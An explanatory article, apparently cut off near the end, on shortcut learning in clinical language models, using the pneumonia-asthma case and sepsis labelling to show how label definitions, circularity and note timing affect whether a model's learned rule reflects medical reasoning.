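# Shortcut learning in clinical language models and how to test whether a learned rule reflects medical reasoning

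## What a shortcut is and how it arises in clinical notes

A clinical language model takes the text of a medical record and predicts something about the patient, such as whether she has pneumonia or will die within a month. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the answers recorded for a large set of past notes, and any rule that achieves this will do. The rule may depend on evidence of the illness, but it may also depend on wording that happened to accompany the answer, such as a phrase doctors use only after they have made the diagnosis. Researchers call learning to rely on such wording shortcut learning. It is hard to notice from test results because a model that does this can score as well as one that relies on evidence of the illness, and sometimes better.

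### Clinical notes

A clinical note is free text that a nurse, doctor or other specialist enters in a patient's electronic record. Yan, Gustad and Nytrø (2021), in *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning*, sort these notes by author and timing. At admission, a doctor or nurse writes a history-and-physical note covering the complaint, past illnesses, examination findings, probable diagnosis and plan. During the stay, staff write about one progress note per shift, which reaches the record four to eight hours late. The discharge summary, written at the end of the stay or a few days later, summarizes the whole stay, including the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up plan. Billing codes, which researchers often use as labels, arrive days to months later.

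A clinical note is always an indirect record of the patient's condition. It contains what a clinician had noticed, concluded and thought worth typing by the time it was written. Software also supplies some of the text. At the two University of Washington hospitals in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, staff type nearly all progress notes into templates that automatically import medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results.

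The clinical notes that researchers can easily get are a lopsided sample. Much of the work in this field uses MIMIC, a set of public, de-identified datasets from one Boston hospital. Its current text collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), has 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports, but no admission or progress notes. Researchers who use it therefore start with the kind of note most likely to contain the answer a model is meant to predict. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They simulated patients at admission and wanted a system to infer the outcome from symptoms, earlier conditions and risk factors.

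### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models

To train a classifier, a researcher collects notes, labels each one with the recorded answer, and divides them at random into training and test sets. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used 49,832 discharge notes from intensive care patients in MIMIC. Their label was death within 30 days of leaving hospital, taken from a death registry. They kept all of a patient's notes in the same set so that the model could not score well by recognising a patient.

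The usual model for this job is an encoder, a neural network that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the text both before and after it. BERT is the best-known family. Before fine-tuning, the encoder has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer, the classification head, and adjusts the network's weights on the labelled notes until its outputs come close to the labels. ClinicalBERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Mu and Chen split their notes into overlapping chunks and combined the results. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) introduces an encoder that takes up to 8,192 tokens and can process most notes whole.

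The same notes can be used to predict very different outcomes. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* describes NYUTron, a model trained on one health system's notes and then fine-tuned for five tasks, including predicting death in hospital and denial of an insurance claim. Hospital text evidently contains a good deal of administrative information, and a training procedure does not separate it from the information that users regard as medical.

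With a prompted large language model, the user describes the task in words and the model's weights stay unchanged. *DeVisE* (2025) tells the model that it is an expert in predicting death in intensive care, gives it an admission note and asks for a 0 (survival) or a 1 (death). Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or in-context learning if the prompt also contains a few solved examples.

A fine-tuned model can learn any link between wording and label in its training notes, including one peculiar to a single hospital. A zero-shot model has seen no labels for the task, so it cannot learn local habits that way, but it retains associations from its earlier training. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tests for one such association, whether language models report drug use in patients whose notes mention only alcohol or smoking, by comparing false-positive rates in notes with and without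 such mentions. Prompted models may also predict an outcome too often or too rarely. In *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (2025), zero-shot Llama-3.1-8B did no better than trained classifiers, and its share of positive predictions was far from the true share.

### What the scores measure

One set of counts can illustrate most of the standard scores that recur in this literature. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, sorted 4,352 hospital patients with pneumonia into low and high risk of death. One version of their program labeled 4,305 patients low risk, of whom 3,883 survived and 422 died. It labeled the other 47 high risk, of whom 18 survived and 29 died.

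- Precision is the share of the cases placed in a class that belong there. For low risk it is 3,883 of 4,305, or 0.90.
- Recall is the share of the cases belonging to a class that the model finds: 3,883 of the 3,901 survivors, or 0.995.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.95 here.
- Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. For high risk, precision is 0.62, recall 0.06 and F1 0.12, so macro F1 is only 0.53.
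- AUROC (often just AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about one in ten has the outcome.

The program in this example was right about 90% of patients but missed 422 of 451 deaths. Calling every patient low risk would have been almost as accurate. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. In Mu and Chen's data, only about 1,830 notes precede a death, so a model that always predicts survival is right 96% of the time.

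Macro F1 and AUROC guard against that mistake. They do not guard against shortcuts, since every score in the list compares predictions with labels and takes no account of how the model arrived at them. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, fine-tuned GatorTron, an encoder with 345 million parameters, to recognise stigmatizing and privileging language in delivery notes from a New York health system. It reached a macro F1 of 0.96 and beat larger generative models, among them a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On discharge summaries from the Boston hospital the score fell below 0.70. (The comparison with prompting has precedents. The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* cites a study in which a fine-tuned clinical encoder beat GPT-3. Both results concern models that are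 now old, and they should not be stretched to the newest ones.)

A fall like that is a warning sign but not proof of a shortcut. Landi and colleagues note that a word can be neutral in one specialty and stigmatizing in another, so a model might have learned the New York usage correctly and still fail in Boston.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. Of all the decision rules a model could adopt, some work on the training set, fewer also work on new test cases from the same source, and fewer still also work on test cases that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on new cases from the same source but fails on those that differ systematically. For clinical notes, this means a decision rule that works on the data a model was built with but fails when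 the link between a cue and the label changes. A cue is any feature of the note a model may use, such as a word, phrase or heading.

In their toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position. It could equally have learned to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape, size and position all distinguished the stars from the moons in the training pictures, so testing the network on more pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which one it was using.

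Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays well at the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the film, and this helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

On this account, a shortcut arises when the data contain a cue that correlates with the label and the training method rewards any feature that separates the classes. Ordinary classifier training always meets the second condition. Adding more data from the same source does little about the first, because a larger set of notes from one hospital reflects the same documentation habits. Clinical notes contain unusually many cues because experts write them while working out the answer and record their conclusions as they go.

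### The pneumonia study

The best-known medical example predates language models and involves no free text. In the 1990s, a group based in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. Clinical experts picked 46 findings for each patient, including asthma. The group built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included a neural network, logistic regression and the rule learner that produced the counts above. A typical rule from that learner predicts death if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Over the range the group examined, the methods' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

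All of these patients had been in hospital. To apply the results to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and they stated the assumption openly.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the project's datasets the rule learner found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Cooper and colleagues do not print this rule, and the story comes from Caruana, who was one of them. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking it to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals tended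 to send them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, since the 46 findings include nothing about treatment that could confirm it.

A model with this rule would mark asthmatic patients as low risk. Low-risk patients go home, where asthmatics would lose the care that had lowered their risk. The rule counts as a shortcut, even though the pattern was true, because using the model would break the link between cue and label that the rule depends on. Testing at another hospital would probably not have revealed the problem, because the same pattern appeared in the 78-hospital data and should appear at any hospital that treats asthmatics aggressively.

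The neural network was the most accurate model. On one dataset it had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the 14,199 patients its lead was about 0.02. The group still decided to go forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it had a single visible weight for asthma, which anyone could set to zero or reverse. The group could have repaired the network too, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they worried more about what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received aggressive care, in which case the network would have recommended sending them home.

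That worry now looks justified. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to data from the 14,199 patients. This kind of model adds up a separate, plottable risk curve for each finding and for a few pairs of findings. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, intensive care explains these patterns too, and they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model.

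Caruana sees a legitimate use for the asthma rule. An insurer forecasting how many patients will survive, so that it can set prices and reserves, would predict more accurately with the rule because its patients will continue to receive the usual care. But the same rule is dangerous for deciding whom to admit. We therefore have to specify the decision a rule will inform before we can judge whether the rule is valid.

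### Three comparisons

A rule can be compared with the labels, the model, or the illness, and the pneumonia group had good evidence for only some of these comparisons.

Fit is how well a rule agrees with the labels. The asthma rule fitted because asthmatic patients in the data died less often. Fidelity is how well a rule agrees with the model's own predictions. For the neural network, the evidence of fidelity was indirect, because the rule came from a different program and Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had learned it too. This inference is reasonable because logistic regression and the additive model both learned the pattern, but they report no check of the rule against the network's output. Clinical validity is how well a rule tracks the clinical concept, meaning the patient state the model is supposed to recognise or predict, in the setting where people will use the model.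 The asthma rule was not clinically valid for deciding which patients to admit.

A model can fit its labels without being clinically valid, because a label only stands in for the thing of interest. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, argue that labels are training targets and need not represent reality. In the pneumonia data, the label accurately recorded who died under the treatment each patient received, but the decision depended on the patient's risk of dying if sent home.

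A rule can pass any two of the three comparisons and fail the third. Suppose ten patients arrive with a cough, and the label is a billing code for pneumonia.

| Invented case | Agrees with label | Agrees with model | Agrees with illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. If the note has the heading "Pneumonia pathway", predict pneumonia | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B. If there is fever, low oxygen and a new shadow on the X-ray, predict pneumonia | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
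| C. The same rule as in B, at a hospital with careless coding | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In case A, six notes have the heading. The coders bill from it and the model relies on it, but nurses open the pathway for anyone with a fever, and only two of the six patients have pneumonia. In case B, five patients meet the rule, and all five have pneumonia and the code. The model flags notes that name an antibiotic, so it misses two of the five and wrongly flags two patients who take one for acne. In case C, the coders forgot to code two of the five. A model trained on many such records can still flag all five, because most patients with that clinical picture have the code.

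An ordinary test set would not expose the heading in case A or the missing codes in case C, because its labels are assumed to be correct. Case B is difficult for an auditor because the rule is medically sound, matches the records, and would win a doctor's approval, but the model does something else.

### Misleading cues in notes

The cues that mislead models in clinical text fall into roughly five kinds. The sample sentences are invented.

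The most obvious shortcut is a diagnosis already stated in the note, such as "Assessment: community-acquired pneumonia, day 3 of antibiotics." A model that flags the patient based on this sentence has repeated a doctor's conclusion. That may be enough for billing, but it is useless to a doctor who wants a warning before the diagnosis. Discharge summaries contain many such sentences, and so do some parts of admission notes, because admission notes usually name a probable diagnosis.

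A note may also reveal a care decision already made, as in "Daughter will collect him tomorrow, rehab bed confirmed." This wording reflects the plan of people who have already judged the patient well enough to leave, and doesn't mention disease. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) finds that models that predict discharge are vulnerable to such wording even after researchers filter the notes by time.

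Templates and writing habits are harder for readers to spot because people skip over text such as "=== ICU TRANSFER NOTE === Sections marked * are mandatory." Mu and Chen list headers, separators, repeated boilerplate and local coding patterns among the features that can correlate with an outcome only because of how notes are documented. Information that staff leave out can also correlate with an outcome in this way. The additive model for pneumonia predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can point to kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest this is because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy.

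Patient traits, such as those in "82-year-old widow, lives alone, former smoker," are more ambiguous. Age raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, so a model that ignored it would be worse. Age becomes a shortcut when the model uses it in place of signs of illness, or gives it more weight than the medicine warrants. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* addresses this difficulty and cautions auditors that a network may encode a trait internally while its predictions hardly depend on it. Finding that a model encodes age is therefore weak evidence that its predictions rely on age.

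The asthma rule belongs to the last kind, an effect of treatment. Another example might be a note that reads "Blood pressure 118/70 on norepinephrine." The pressure is normal because a powerful drug is keeping it up. A model that has learned to associate normal pressure with survival will treat the patient as healthy unless it also accounts for the drug. Every word in the sentence is clinically relevant, so a list of suspicious headings and phrases would not catch this shortcut.

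## Defining the disease and the label before judging the model

Suppose an auditor extracts this rule from a sepsis model: if blood creatinine is above 2.0 and the patient is on antibiotics, predict sepsis. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, so a doctor would probably find the rule sensible. But "sepsis" can mean the patient's condition or a label in the dataset, which someone computed or entered by hand. Unless the auditor writes down separate definitions of the condition and the label, it is easy to assume that a rule that agrees with one also agrees with the other.

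Sepsis is a good example because the task force that defined it kept the disease separate from the criteria used to label it. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection, which means that the body's reaction to an infection is injuring its own organs. No test can confirm this, and no current clinical measure captures the dysregulated response, so the task force added separate criteria that a hospital can check.

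### Three ways to label sepsis

In an invented example, a man recovering from surgery has a creatinine of 1.0 on Monday. At 10:00 on Tuesday he has a fever, and a nurse draws blood cultures. At 14:00 a doctor orders antibiotics as a precaution. At 8:00 on Wednesday his creatinine is 2.3. His doctors blame the rise on contrast dye from a scan, the cultures grow nothing, and the discharge summary does not mention sepsis.

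Billing codes are the easiest label to get because hospitals already have them. A researcher chooses which codes count and labels every stay that has one as positive. *Biomarker-Based Assessment Model for Detecting Sepsis* uses 18 codes or code families. The surgical patient has none of them, so this label is negative.

The main weakness of diagnosis codes is timing. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) leaves them out of its inputs because MIMIC-IV stores them without a time. A code may show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but not on which day. Money and habit also affect coding. Singer and colleagues list coding that favours reimbursement among the likely reasons why reported sepsis is increasing in some countries. A model that reads discharge summaries can match the code just by finding the diagnosis stated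 there.

The Sepsis-3 label comes from measurements and orders. It relies on SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. A creatinine of 1.0 adds no points and one of 2.3 adds two. The rule is:

label = [rise in SOFA ≥ 2] × [suspected infection]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One can assume a starting score of zero for patients with no known earlier organ problems.

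"Suspected infection" needs a computable definition too. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, searched hospital records for antibiotics combined with a culture of blood or another body fluid. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours. The earlier event marks the onset of infection, and SOFA scores are counted from 48 hours before onset to 24 hours after. By this rule the surgical patient has sepsis, with infection starting at 10:00 on Tuesday.

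His doctors disagree, for a reason the formula doesn't take into account. It checks whether organ dysfunction and suspected infection occur together, but not whether the infection caused the dysfunction. It also misses patients for whom nobody ordered cultures, and it needs data that may not exist. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* adopts Sepsis-3 but warns that SOFA can be hard to score outside intensive care.

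Half of the formula also records what doctors did. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from leakage in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. An order for cultures may have a valid time stamp and be visible when the model makes its prediction, but it still shows that someone already suspected an infection.

The third option is to ask the doctors. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) did this in a 22-bed surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, for *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*. Each afternoon, a senior intensivist completed a tablet questionnaire on each patient and chose one of five working diagnoses: three grades of sepsis, SIRS (body-wide inflammation, whatever its cause), or neither sepsis nor SIRS. On six days a second intensivist also rated the patients, 127 in all. The paired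 ratings agreed closely on whether a patient had sepsis, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The doctors' labels agreed much less with Sepsis-3 labels computed from the records, scoring 0.34 on a similar scale, Cohen's kappa.

Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022), in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, analysed 7,291 questionnaires from the survey's first year and found the source of much of the disagreement. Of 314 stays that the doctors labelled septic, 52 lacked the required combination of antibiotic and culture orders. Over whole stays, Sepsis-3 identified 67% of those the doctors called septic and correctly classified 94% of the rest as not septic. When it also had to identify sepsis no later than the doctors' first sepsis label and at most 24 hours before it, it found only about 55%, and for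 sepsis that began during the stay the consensus criteria found between 29% and 38%. The organ-failure half of the rule hardly distinguished septic from non-septic patients in this unit, because SOFA was at least 2 on 89.5% of the questionnaires where the doctors saw no sepsis.

These figures show that the two labels differ, but not which is closer to the illness, since there is no independent test. Lindner and colleagues say that a working diagnosis does not imply certainty. They also found only slight agreement between doctors on whether they suspected an infection, and conclude that the concept is unclear. The wording of the question may be partly responsible. Doctors answered yes to suspecting an infection on about 6% of the forms for septic shock but named a site of infection on 97%, so some may have taken "suspected" to mean "not yet confirmed".

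### Circularity

A label computed from measurements creates a trap for anyone who also gives those measurements to the model:

1. A researcher computes the sepsis label from creatinine, bilirubin, culture orders and the other items in the formula.
2. The same items go into the model's input.
3. Training rewards any function that reproduces the labels, and the formula does so exactly. Once the model has it, other signs of illness add nothing.
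4. The test set has the same inputs and labels from the same formula, so the model scores almost perfectly.
5. In use, some of the defining measurements are late or missing, and the model has learned no other pattern to fall back on.

Schamoni and colleagues compare this to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw after weighing the riders on a beam balance. The balance works by the same law, so the test assumes what it is meant to check. A spring scale would avoid this circularity because it doesn't rely on the law of the lever.

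Sepsis models are often trained on datasets that contain the measurements used to define their labels. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, cite a review of 22 sepsis-prediction studies in which all but one did this, taking their labels from consensus rules. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025), models predict Sepsis-3 hour by hour from 7 vital signs and 41 laboratory measurements. A list that long very probably includes measurements used in SOFA.

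Using free text does not avoid the problem. Templates import laboratory results into notes, and a note may also have a sentence such as "cultures sent, started on piperacillin", which contains the whole infection half of the formula.

Predicting a few hours ahead may not avoid this circularity either. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, expect it to persist because a patient's measurements change slowly and many datasets carry the last value forward until a new one arrives. Their experiments do not test this, but the 48-hour window is another reason to expect it, since a creatinine value from the day before the recorded onset can already count towards the label.

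Papers differ on whether circularity counts as leakage. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review, classes diagnostic criteria used as inputs as "direct leakage". Hagmann and colleagues distinguish the two, because leaked information should never have been in the input, whereas a doctor may properly diagnose sepsis from creatinine. The fault is using creatinine both to define the label and to predict it. Circularity also differs from a shortcut, which can change from one hospital to the next. The link between bilirubin and the liver score cannot, because it holds by definition.

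### Detecting a rebuilt definition

Hagmann and colleagues detect circularity with generalized additive models, the kind that gave the readable risk curves in the pneumonia study. They measure how well such a model reproduces the labels with a statistic called D². For numerical labels with normally distributed errors it is

D² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a label, ŷ the model's prediction and ȳ the average label. A model that always predicts the average gets 0, and one that reproduces every label gets 1, or 100%.

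The first step of the procedure is to fit a model to each combination of the inputs that correlate most strongly with the label, and look for a combination with D² close to 100%. If several tie, the procedure selects the simplest, which is the one with the fewest effective degrees of freedom (roughly, how many adjustable numbers the curves use). The second step is to add the remaining inputs and check whether their curves go flat at zero, which Hagmann and colleagues call nullification. Flat curves indicate that the selected inputs define the label, because inputs that merely correlate with it would leave something for the others to explain.

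This example uses five invented patients to show the arithmetic. The label is the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on bilirubin, a pigment that the liver normally clears from the blood.

| Patient | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Platelets (thousands/µL) | Liver score | Predicted from platelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 250 | 2 | 1 |
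| 4 | 7.0 | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 150 | 4 | 3 |

The average score is 2, so the denominator of D² is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The last column comes from the best straight line through the platelet counts. The line's squared errors are 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so its D² is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. A bilirubin curve with steps at the official thresholds makes no errors, so its D² is 100%. In a model with both inputs, the platelet curve is flat.

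Suppose a sixth patient has 150,000 platelets and a bilirubin of 7.0 that nobody has measured yet. The software fills in a normal value of 0.8, so the model returns a liver score of 0. The true score is 3, which the crude platelet line would have returned.

The real data came from 620 patients in the Mannheim unit, this time labelled by formula.

| Label | Defining inputs found | D² without them | D² with them |
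|---|---|---|---|
| Liver SOFA | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney SOFA | Creatinine, 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

In the liver model, the steps in the bilirubin curve fell exactly at the thresholds in the definition. The kidney score takes the worse of two values. A sum of separate curves cannot reproduce that exactly, so 95% is about the best one could expect.

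For sepsis, the procedure nullified SOFA, even though SOFA is half of the Sepsis-3 definition. Hagmann and colleagues trace this to the data, in which only 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected or verified infection had a SOFA score below 2. Infection alone therefore implied the sepsis label 98% of the time. The procedure finds inputs that are sufficient to rebuild the label in a particular dataset, so it can overlook part of the definition. If the auditor knows how the researchers computed the labels, it is safer to take the list of defining measurements from the definition itself.

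The procedure is more useful for a closed model, because it works equally well on the model's predictions instead of the labels. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on all 43 inputs to predict the liver score. It was right on 97% of test cases, and an additive model with bilirubin as its only input reproduced its predictions with a D² of 99%. When they replaced bilirubin with its average value at test time, the network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76%, about what it would get by always predicting 0.

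However, a network trained without bilirubin also reached only 76%. The first network had learned nothing it could use in place of bilirubin, but there may have been little else to learn for the liver score. To apply the procedure to a text model, someone would first have to extract the measurements from the notes, because the procedure needs them as separate inputs.

### Training on clinicians' labels

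Schamoni and colleagues collected the doctors' judgements to avoid circular labels. They trained models on 200 patients who developed sepsis on or after their second day in the unit and 420 who did not. The inputs were 42 routine measurements plus age and sex, with an optional list of earlier illnesses. A small neural network using all of these had an AUROC of 0.84 four hours before the recorded onset, 0.82 at twelve hours and 0.67 at twenty-four. A linear model did nearly as well. Reported AUROCs for earlier models with circular labels were about 0.83 over similar intervals, but differences in data and targets rule out a strict comparison.

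The linear model had clearly not reproduced SOFA. It associated higher platelet counts with more risk and higher creatinine with less. SOFA does the opposite, giving points for low platelets and high creatinine. The creatinine weight deserves the same suspicion as the asthma rule. Schamoni and colleagues offer biological explanations for the platelet and creatinine weights, but they found them after seeing the weights, and correlated inputs make single weights hard to interpret.

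Labels of this kind take a lot of senior doctors' time. Senior doctors completed about 20 forms a day for a year, all in one unit where nearly half of the stays were neurosurgical. The survey also affected what it measured, since five of six intensivists interviewed afterwards said it had influenced how they evaluated and treated patients. The timing is coarse too. *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues, 2024) notes that the dataset gives every diagnosis a time of 14:00. A doctor may have recognised the sepsis the evening before, so some of the accuracy at four and twelve hours could come from patients whose treatment had already begun.

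It is also unclear how independent the labels are of the official definitions. Schamoni and colleagues write that the doctors were told to use their expert knowledge rather than apply guidelines strictly, but Lindner and colleagues write that the doctors received no instructions. Either way, the doctors could see the same laboratory results as the model, so their labels are not independent of the measurements, even if they are independent of the formula.

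### When rebuilding the definition is a success

A model that reproduces the Sepsis-3 criteria is following a medical rule that 31 professional societies endorsed. This is what a hospital wants if, for example, it needs to know which of last month's patients met the criteria and whether staff treated them in time. The clinical concept and the label are then both "meets the Sepsis-3 criteria", so a model that reproduces the formula is correct. Ordinary code could apply the formula to values in tables, so a language model is useful only if some of the values are in free text. Missing data can still cause errors, and the auditor should check that the model reports a missing bilirubin value instead of assuming a healthy liver.

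An early-warning system, by contrast, is meant to alert staff to developing sepsis before they act. The rebuilt formula cannot raise an alarm until a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, because that is one of its conditions. In the Mannheim data, where suspected infection alone nearly reproduced the label, such a model would give doctors little information beyond what they already suspected. It would be just as useless for discovering new signs of sepsis, because nullification hides them.

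An early-warning model can still use creatinine, since a rising value is real evidence of organ damage and a doctor would take it into account. Hagmann and colleagues suggest either keeping the labelling separate from the inputs or changing the task to forecasting. The first option discards good evidence unless the label comes from somewhere else, such as the doctors. Staniek and colleagues tried the second by forecasting 131 clinical variables 24 hours ahead in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston data, and applying the Sepsis-3 formula to the forecasts. This lets a doctor inspect the predicted creatinine directly.

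They argue that this rules out shortcuts, leakage and circularity. That is true of the final step, which is fixed arithmetic, but the forecasting model could still learn local treatment habits, and the result still misses whatever Sepsis-3 misses. Forecasting is also the harder part. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) found in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* that fine-tuned language models applied the formula almost perfectly but were worse at predicting future values.

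### What to write down before opening the model

An auditor can settle most of this on one page before looking at any rule. For a sepsis model, the page should contain:

- The clinical concept, in words that a doctor would accept, with the patients and the moment it applies to. It should not include "not yet recognised by staff". Yang and colleagues point out that this would make the model early by definition, when its earliness is something to test.
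- The decision that the prediction will inform, such as calling a doctor to the bedside or counting last month's cases.
- The exact recipe for the label. For billing codes this is the list of codes. For Sepsis-3 it includes the time windows, the assumed starting score, the treatment of missing values and the version of SOFA, since *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) introduced new thresholds. For clinicians' labels it covers who judged, when, and what they could see.
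- The known gaps between label and concept, with numbers where they exist, and a plan for chart review of disputed cases.
- Every measurement or order that helps to define the label, and every way it could reach the model, including through free text.
- Which rules would count as a success and which as a failure. "Creatinine above 2.0 and on antibiotics" would pass as part of a guideline check and fail as an early warning, and the auditor should commit to that before finding out whether the model uses it.

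## Choosing the prediction time and the notes the model may read

The definitions specify what the model should predict, but the auditor also has to decide when the model makes the prediction and which notes it may read at that moment. Allowing every note with a timestamp earlier than the event is too weak a rule for free text.

Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient's spine in the morning and writes at 17:30, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled." The patient leaves the next day. The surgeon also decides when the patient goes home, so a model that reads the note at 18:00 has access to the decision that will bring about the outcome, even though the note contains no information from the future. This is leakage if the model is meant to help with that decision.

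Timestamps are also inexact, because the events in a note happen at one time and the text becomes visible to colleagues at another. Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, point out that a note describing a possible infection may enter the record after the patient has had antibiotics. Yang and colleagues advise freezing the record as it stood at the moment of prediction, since the final values in a database may differ from what anyone could see then.

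Researchers usually combine several filters, and every one of them lets something through.

### Dropping discharge summaries

Leaving out discharge summaries is an easy way to remove the notes most likely to state the answer, but it can also remove much of the available text. In MIMIC-IV-Note, only radiology reports would remain.

That step alone is not enough. Feng and colleagues criticise an earlier sepsis study for stopping there, because doctors write a diagnosis into ordinary notes once they become aware of the symptoms. Their own model used notes from MIMIC-III to predict which patients with SIRS, the body-wide inflammation that often precedes sepsis, would become septic. They noticed that septic and non-septic patients had different mixtures of note types. A model could have learned this difference regardless of the notes' wording, so they kept only nursing and physician notes.

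### Cutting at a fixed hour

Another option is to give the model only the notes from the first 24 or 48 hours of each stay. This cutoff is the same for every patient and doesn't depend on the outcome. It removes most of what staff record near the end of a stay, such as orders for comfort care.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, measured how much difference this makes when predicting death in hospital. Their model reads coded events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin, and no text. They made predictions from three inputs: the network's internal state averaged over the stay, a "sparse" version of that state with only a few active features at a time, and a count of the event codes. The figures are AUROCs.

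| Dataset and input | First 48 hours | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 hospitals), sparse features | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| eICU, internal state | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| eICU, event counts | 0.827 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV, sparse features | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV, internal state | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| MIMIC-IV, event counts | 0.864 | 0.945 |

Some of the whole-stay scores are suspiciously close to perfect. They are also a poor basis for choosing a method. The sparse features score best on whole stays in both datasets, but at 48 hours they do worse than the internal state in both, and worse than counting codes on MIMIC-IV.

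Leakage explains only part of the gap, because a patient's last day also contains real signs of dying, and a prediction made closer to the event is easier. Sainsbury and colleagues mention removing the code for death from the event counts, but not from the sequences that the network read. If it stayed there, part of the 0.998 comes from deaths already recorded in the input.

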